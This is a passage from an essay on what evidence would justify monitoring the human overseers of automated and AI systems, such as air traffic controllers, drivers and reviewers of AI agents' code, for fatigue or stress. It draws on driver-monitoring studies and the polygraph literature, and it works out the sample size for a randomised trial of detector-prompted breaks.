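Supporters of sensors can fairly reply that most of these methods are too slow for an emergency. Two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed get about five kilometres closer every ten seconds. At the airport's rate of two planted threats a day, a controller would see one about every four hours. If she fell asleep just after catching one, the next would come far too late to help.

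Planting errors in live air traffic would also be dangerous. A screener can look at the bag again, but a controller who responds to a fake conflict may turn a real aircraft into the path of another. Her employer would have to run the tests in a simulator, where she may behave differently because she knows no one can get hurt.

A camera is the better tool for detecting that someone's eyes have closed. It can set off an alarm within seconds, and a colleague can see at once whether the alarm is right. But the camera would not detect that a wide-awake developer was approving a dangerous command.

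## What evidence would justify monitoring overseers?

An employer who wants a fatigue camera to put a private "take a break?" message on a controller's screen needs much less evidence than one who wants to use it to send her home. The alarm has to be right more often when a mistake does more harm, and the kind of evidence should change too:

| What happens after an alarm | What the employer should be able to show first |
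|---|---|
| Only the overseer sees it | The detector works on people like her, and gives few enough false alarms that overseers leave it on |
| Some of her work goes to a colleague or a machine | Its readings predict missed errors better than her hours and recent sleep do, and a trial has found that moving the work reduces missed errors |
| She comes off duty | All of that, plus an independent check such as a reaction test, and similar error rates for different groups of staff |
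| Someone accuses her of lying | Evidence about the act itself, such as a log showing that she never opened the file |

Employers may gain less from the later steps than they expect. Deans, Guy and colleagues at TRL interviewed firms about lorry and bus fleets for *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (2025). One firm estimated that about two-thirds of the benefit of driver monitoring comes from informing the driver and a third from giving managers the data. That is one firm's guess, but if it is roughly right, most of the benefit comes from informing the driver, the step that needs the least evidence.

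### Missed errors, not sleepiness

Researchers usually score a detector against a label such as "sleepy" or "hard task". For overseers, the label should be whether they missed an error they could have caught or intervened needlessly. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe the most demanding form of oversight as stepping in when the AI is wrong and trusting it when it is working well.

A detector can perfectly measure what it is designed to measure and still be wrong about whether someone is overseeing a system effectively. Deans and colleagues cite studies in which people supervising partly automated cars often failed to respond promptly to an emerging threat, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Tracking their gaze with a camera would not have revealed the problem.

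The opposite mistake is also possible. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) tested professional drivers in a simulator and on a real railway. Heart rate variability and breathing rate were the most consistent signs of fatigue in both settings, but the drivers' behaviour didn't clearly change. The researchers take this gap as a reason to monitor the body, since it might reveal strain before the driving suffers. That is possible, but an alarm based on those signals could also remove a driver who was driving well. Only a record of later mistakes would show which was happening.

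Grzeszczuk and colleagues point out that an air traffic controller can perform badly without causing a collision. Letting two aircraft get too close also counts as an incident, and they think a clearance that would cause a collision if the radio then failed should count too. Their criteria also include how the controller reacts when a pilot repeats an instruction back incorrectly. The most realistic simulators use people to play the pilots, so a pilot could deliberately read back the wrong altitude while researchers record whether the controller notices. Researchers could test oversight of AI in the same way, by having the software recommend a route that conflicts with another aircraft.

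### New people, other rooms, later months

The National Research Council wrote that nobody should take a scoring system for lie detection seriously until it has performed well on people other than those used to develop it. The same standard makes sense for detecting fatigue and stress. A detector for overseers also has to work in rooms with different lighting and screens, and keep working months later, after staff and software have changed.

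An employer could begin by running the detector for several weeks with the alarms switched off and comparing its readings with the errors people miss. This measures its accuracy more fairly, because people aren't yet responding to alarms, for example by drinking coffee. The results should include how many false alarms the detector would have raised per shift and the share of the time when the sensor had no usable signal.

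Missing data can make a bad device look good by keeping its false-alarm count low. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), by the motoring organisation NRMA, describes an Australian project that tested several products on a closed track. One product measured the heart through the steering wheel, but drivers moved their hands so much that it lost most of its usefulness. It raised no false heart-based fatigue alarms because it never raised any, even when driving was clearly impaired. A system built into a Subaru did raise alarms, but it caught only about 10% of severe impairment events and had a false-alarm rate of 33%.

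Tests in ordinary workplaces are still uncommon. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of sensors for factory workers, describes one system that predicted physical fatigue in 43 people in a real factory, but finds that researchers mostly validate such systems under controlled conditions. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* describes its results as preliminary and calls for larger, more varied groups and for studies that check whether the system is equally reliable for different kinds of people.

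### Beating the clock

A detector also has to add to what the employer already knows, which researchers call incremental validity. This requirement is easy to overlook because fatigue is more common at some times of day than others.

In a hypothetical group of 100 controllers, half work days and half work nights. Two of the day controllers and 18 of the night controllers are impaired. A rule that flags everyone on nights catches 18 of the 20 impaired people and wrongly flags 32 of the other 80. This rule has a sensitivity of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 40% and an AUC of 0.75, without any sensor. A camera with the same AUC might only be distinguishing night shifts from day shifts. To be useful, it has to distinguish the 18 impaired people on nights from the 32 others on the same shift.

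The calculation is harder for products that already use the time of day. Deans and colleagues note that many systems in cars combine steering data with the time of day and the length of the drive. Combining them is sensible, but a good score for the whole product doesn't show how much the steering data contributed.

A proper test would first predict overseers' missed errors from shift length, time of day and recent sleep, then add the detector's readings and check whether the predictions improve for people whose data weren't used to build the model. The first step should also include overseers' own ratings of how tired they feel, since these are very easy to collect.

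Sleep records have partly passed a test like this. *Sleep, time, and space* reports that truck drivers braked hard more often when their sleep predicted greater fatigue, even after adjusting for the time of day. The half of driving hours with higher predicted fatigue contained 58% of the hard braking, about 38% more than the other half. This link is too weak to judge one driver on one night, but a camera would have to do better than sleep records to be worth buying.

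Another inexpensive alternative to monitoring is a three-minute reaction test before work. In the Australian track study, drivers who failed one made about nine more lane deviations on the drive that followed. There is hardly any evidence on whether lie detection adds to what other methods can predict. For the polygraph, the National Research Council found "essentially no evidence" on this question.

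### When detection doesn't help

Even a detector that passed all these tests might not reduce mistakes. *Testing of Commercially Available Fatigue Monitors* (Haworth and Vulcan, 1991) evaluated three devices in a laboratory: one that detected closed eyes, one that sounded when the wearer's head nodded, and one that tested reaction times. The devices could detect fatigue in some cases, but their warning sounds seldom startled anyone, and they couldn't keep people alert, so performance still got worse.

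These were crude products, and a fault in the eye monitor spoiled part of the evaluation. But the reason they failed still applies, because a buzzer tells a sleepy person something she may already know and doesn't make up for her lost sleep. Similarly, in the Australian project, switching on a more modern technology, a car's lane departure warning, reduced neither drowsiness nor hazardous driving, even though the warnings were presumably mostly right about the car leaving its lane.

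The same project also produced the best evidence for alarms. A randomised trial with fleet drivers compared driving with and without alarms from two eye-tracking systems. According to NRMA, alarms from Optalert cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, with a similar fall in harsh braking. Alarms from Guardian, the other system, came with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering.

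NRMA doesn't give the number of drivers or the margins of error, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are. If each system counted its own drowsiness events, drivers might also have learned to avoid whatever triggered the system. The change in hard braking is more convincing because it is a change in how people drove.

One likely reason these alarms helped when the ones in 1991 didn't is that the drivers acted on them. Those with Optalert alarms napped more often, although nobody had told them to. The Australian Automobile Association, which commissioned the research, also says in *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* that the most effective devices sounded early enough for drivers to act. A controller whose only colleague is already busy can't nap, however early the alarm sounds. The drivers also found Guardian more of a hindrance than they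 had expected, although they worried less about privacy after using it.

### A trial for overseers

None of the studies of people overseeing AI described so far is a comparable trial, but one wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Researchers could recruit people who review an AI agent's code and randomly assign half to take breaks when the detector suggests them and half to take breaks at set times. Both groups would get the same total break time. Comparing monitored reviewers with reviewers who get no extra breaks would be easier, but it might show only that rest is good for people.

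The main measure would be the share of planted errors that each group catches. If fixed breaks lead to a catch rate of 70%, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 80%, the standard formula gives the number of errors each group must see:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 293

The 0.75 is the average of the two catch rates, and the 0.1 is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power).

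The figure of 293 errors per group assumes that every result is independent, but 20 results from one reviewer tend to resemble each other because some people are better at the job. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.05 and each person sees 20 planted errors, researchers must multiply 293 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 570 errors, or about 29 people.

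The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Catch rates compared | Intraclass correlation | Planted errors per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 0.05 | 20 | 29 |
| 70% and 80% | 0.05 | 100 | 18 |
| 70% and 80% | 0.20 | 20 | 71 |
| 70% and 75% | 0.05 | 20 | 122 |

Planting five times as many errors saves only 11 people per group, so recruiting more reviewers is usually the better use of effort.

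A rise of ten points is also optimistic. In a hypothetical team, reviewers are impaired 30% of the time. They catch 49% of errors when impaired and 79% when not, for an average of 70%. Even if a detector recognises 80% of the impaired periods and a break restores full performance half the time, the catch rate rises by only 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 30, or 3.6 points. A trial would need about 240 people per group to detect a gain that small, and more if fixed breaks already provide some of the same benefit. A trial with 29 people per group that found no benefit would therefore be weak evidence that monitoring is useless, though it would make a large benefit less likely.

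Several details could spoil the result. If a colleague covers for a monitored reviewer during her break, the errors he misses should count against monitoring. The researchers should include everyone they assigned to a camera in the results, even people who covered it up or whose eyes the software couldn't follow. A reviewer could see 20 planted errors within three working weeks, but spreading them over several months would be better because people may start to ignore prompts once the novelty wears off.

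A third group who get the same number of prompts at random times would be useful. The National Research Council suggested a similar comparison for the polygraph, between real and bogus examinations, with neither the examiner nor the person examined knowing that the output might be bogus. If random prompts work just as well, the benefit comes from the interruption, which a timer can provide.

The trial should measure harm as carefully as benefit. It should record stress, delays, rejections of good code, resignations, and how often people volunteer that they are tired, since monitoring may discourage them from doing so.

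### Existing frameworks

These tests can build on existing work. Kelley and colleagues at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory divide the development of operator state monitoring into measurement, prediction and interpretation. Researchers first have to find signals that sensors can record in a cockpit, then establish whether those signals predict worse performance or only detect a state, and finally decide how poor the predicted performance must be before the automation steps in. Kelley and colleagues say the last decision will need input from the people who use the system. Overseers should have the same input if they are monitored.

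Grzeszczuk and colleagues' plan, described earlier, moves from simple games through simulators to the real job. At each stage, researchers drop sensors that prove irrelevant or duplicate easier ones. By the time working controllers try the system, it should be less bulky and more obviously useful to them. But during the games, researchers could drop a sensor whose signal matters only in the real job.

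The National Research Council has the most demanding checklist for lie detection. The council asks developers to explain how a truthful person could fail, how a liar could pass, and whether the method works in the same way for everyone. The people who give and score the test should not know who is lying, and developers should report results for everyone tested, including those who are hard to classify. The council also suggested that some studies let people choose whether to commit the act they will later be asked about, as real offenders do. Researchers could do this with code reviewers, using a log to see who had skipped a file.

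Road transport has the most experience with monitoring operators, but Deans and colleagues found no technical standard for testing driver monitoring systems. Suppliers mostly validate their own products, and there is little published data on whether the products reduce collisions or injuries. The EU's approval test sets a minimum for detecting drowsiness but doesn't measure whether warnings prevent crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, comes closer to requiring evidence of a safety benefit. Before it adds a technology to its car ratings, it requires a safety need, designs that can reduce the problem, the potential to improve safety, and an objective test of performance. It doesn't plan to decide on drowsiness and distraction monitoring until 2029, or to include it in ratings before late 2031.

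None of these frameworks was written for people who oversee AI. Set against the tests above, the studies described so far come out like this:

| State | Predicts errors that overseers miss | Works on new people and in new places | Adds to hours, time of day and sleep | Acting on it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Not tested, but tracks missed signals and near-crashes | Partly | Not shown for cameras | Yes for fleet drivers, not tested for overseers |
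| Mental fatigue | Not tested | Early results from train drivers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stress | No reliable link in one small study | Accuracy often drops | Not tested | Not tested |
| Workload | Not tested | Mostly tested in laboratories | Not compared with a simple count of aircraft | Lowered workload in 12 students, effect on missed errors unknown |
| Deception | Not tested | Accuracy often drops | Almost no evidence | Not tested |

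### Should employers wait?

Someone responsible for a nuclear plant or a busy airspace could fairly object that this standard takes too long to meet. Disasters are so rare that no trial will ever be large enough to show that monitoring prevents them, and a tired controller may cause one while researchers are still recruiting participants. On this view, a cheap camera that catches some cases is better than no monitoring.

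Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) took roughly this position before the randomised trial existed. In *Fatigue technology found to deliver safety benefits* (2020), it encouraged companies to adopt the devices, and its fatigue specialist called them a potential game changer. The evidence was thin, since the study relied on consultants' interviews with close to 80 people at 12 companies, which the regulator had picked from those that volunteered (NHVR, 2020). The sample probably left out companies that had tried the devices and given up on them. But the later trial pointed in the same direction, so drivers whose employers adopted the devices early may well have been safer for it.

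The case against acting early is that a camera can make people feel that fatigue has been dealt with. Dawson, Searle and Paterson (2014), in *Look before you (s)leep*, called such devices "understandably appealing as a visible risk control". If that reassurance leads a company to drop its second reviewer, it can easily miss more errors than before. In the earlier example of two reviewers who tend to miss the same hard errors, the pair caught about 85% of errors and one alone caught 70%. A monitoring system that added 3.6 points would bring the remaining reviewer to only 73.6%.

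An organisation can use a system for years without anyone learning whether it works. The National Research Council found that US agencies with polygraph screening programmes didn't collect their data in a form that could be used to assess accuracy.

High stakes are a good reason to do something about tired overseers, but they support shorter shifts and a second reviewer at least as strongly as they support cameras. The evidence from drivers is probably enough to justify privately alerting overseers who seem sleepy, provided that the employer keeps its other precautions in place. Taking work away from overseers, or taking them off duty, needs a trial first.

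An employer in a hurry can do much of both at once. If it plans to put cameras in ten control rooms, it can't install them all on the same day, so it could draw the order by lot, run the same planted errors in every room's simulator sessions from the start, and compare the rooms that have cameras with those that don't have them yet. The Australian project, which compared several products and ran its trial on public roads, had a $1.1 million grant, according to AAA's *Evaluation, validation, and comparison of fatigued driving monitoring technologies*. Comparing control rooms that are getting cameras anyway should cost much less.
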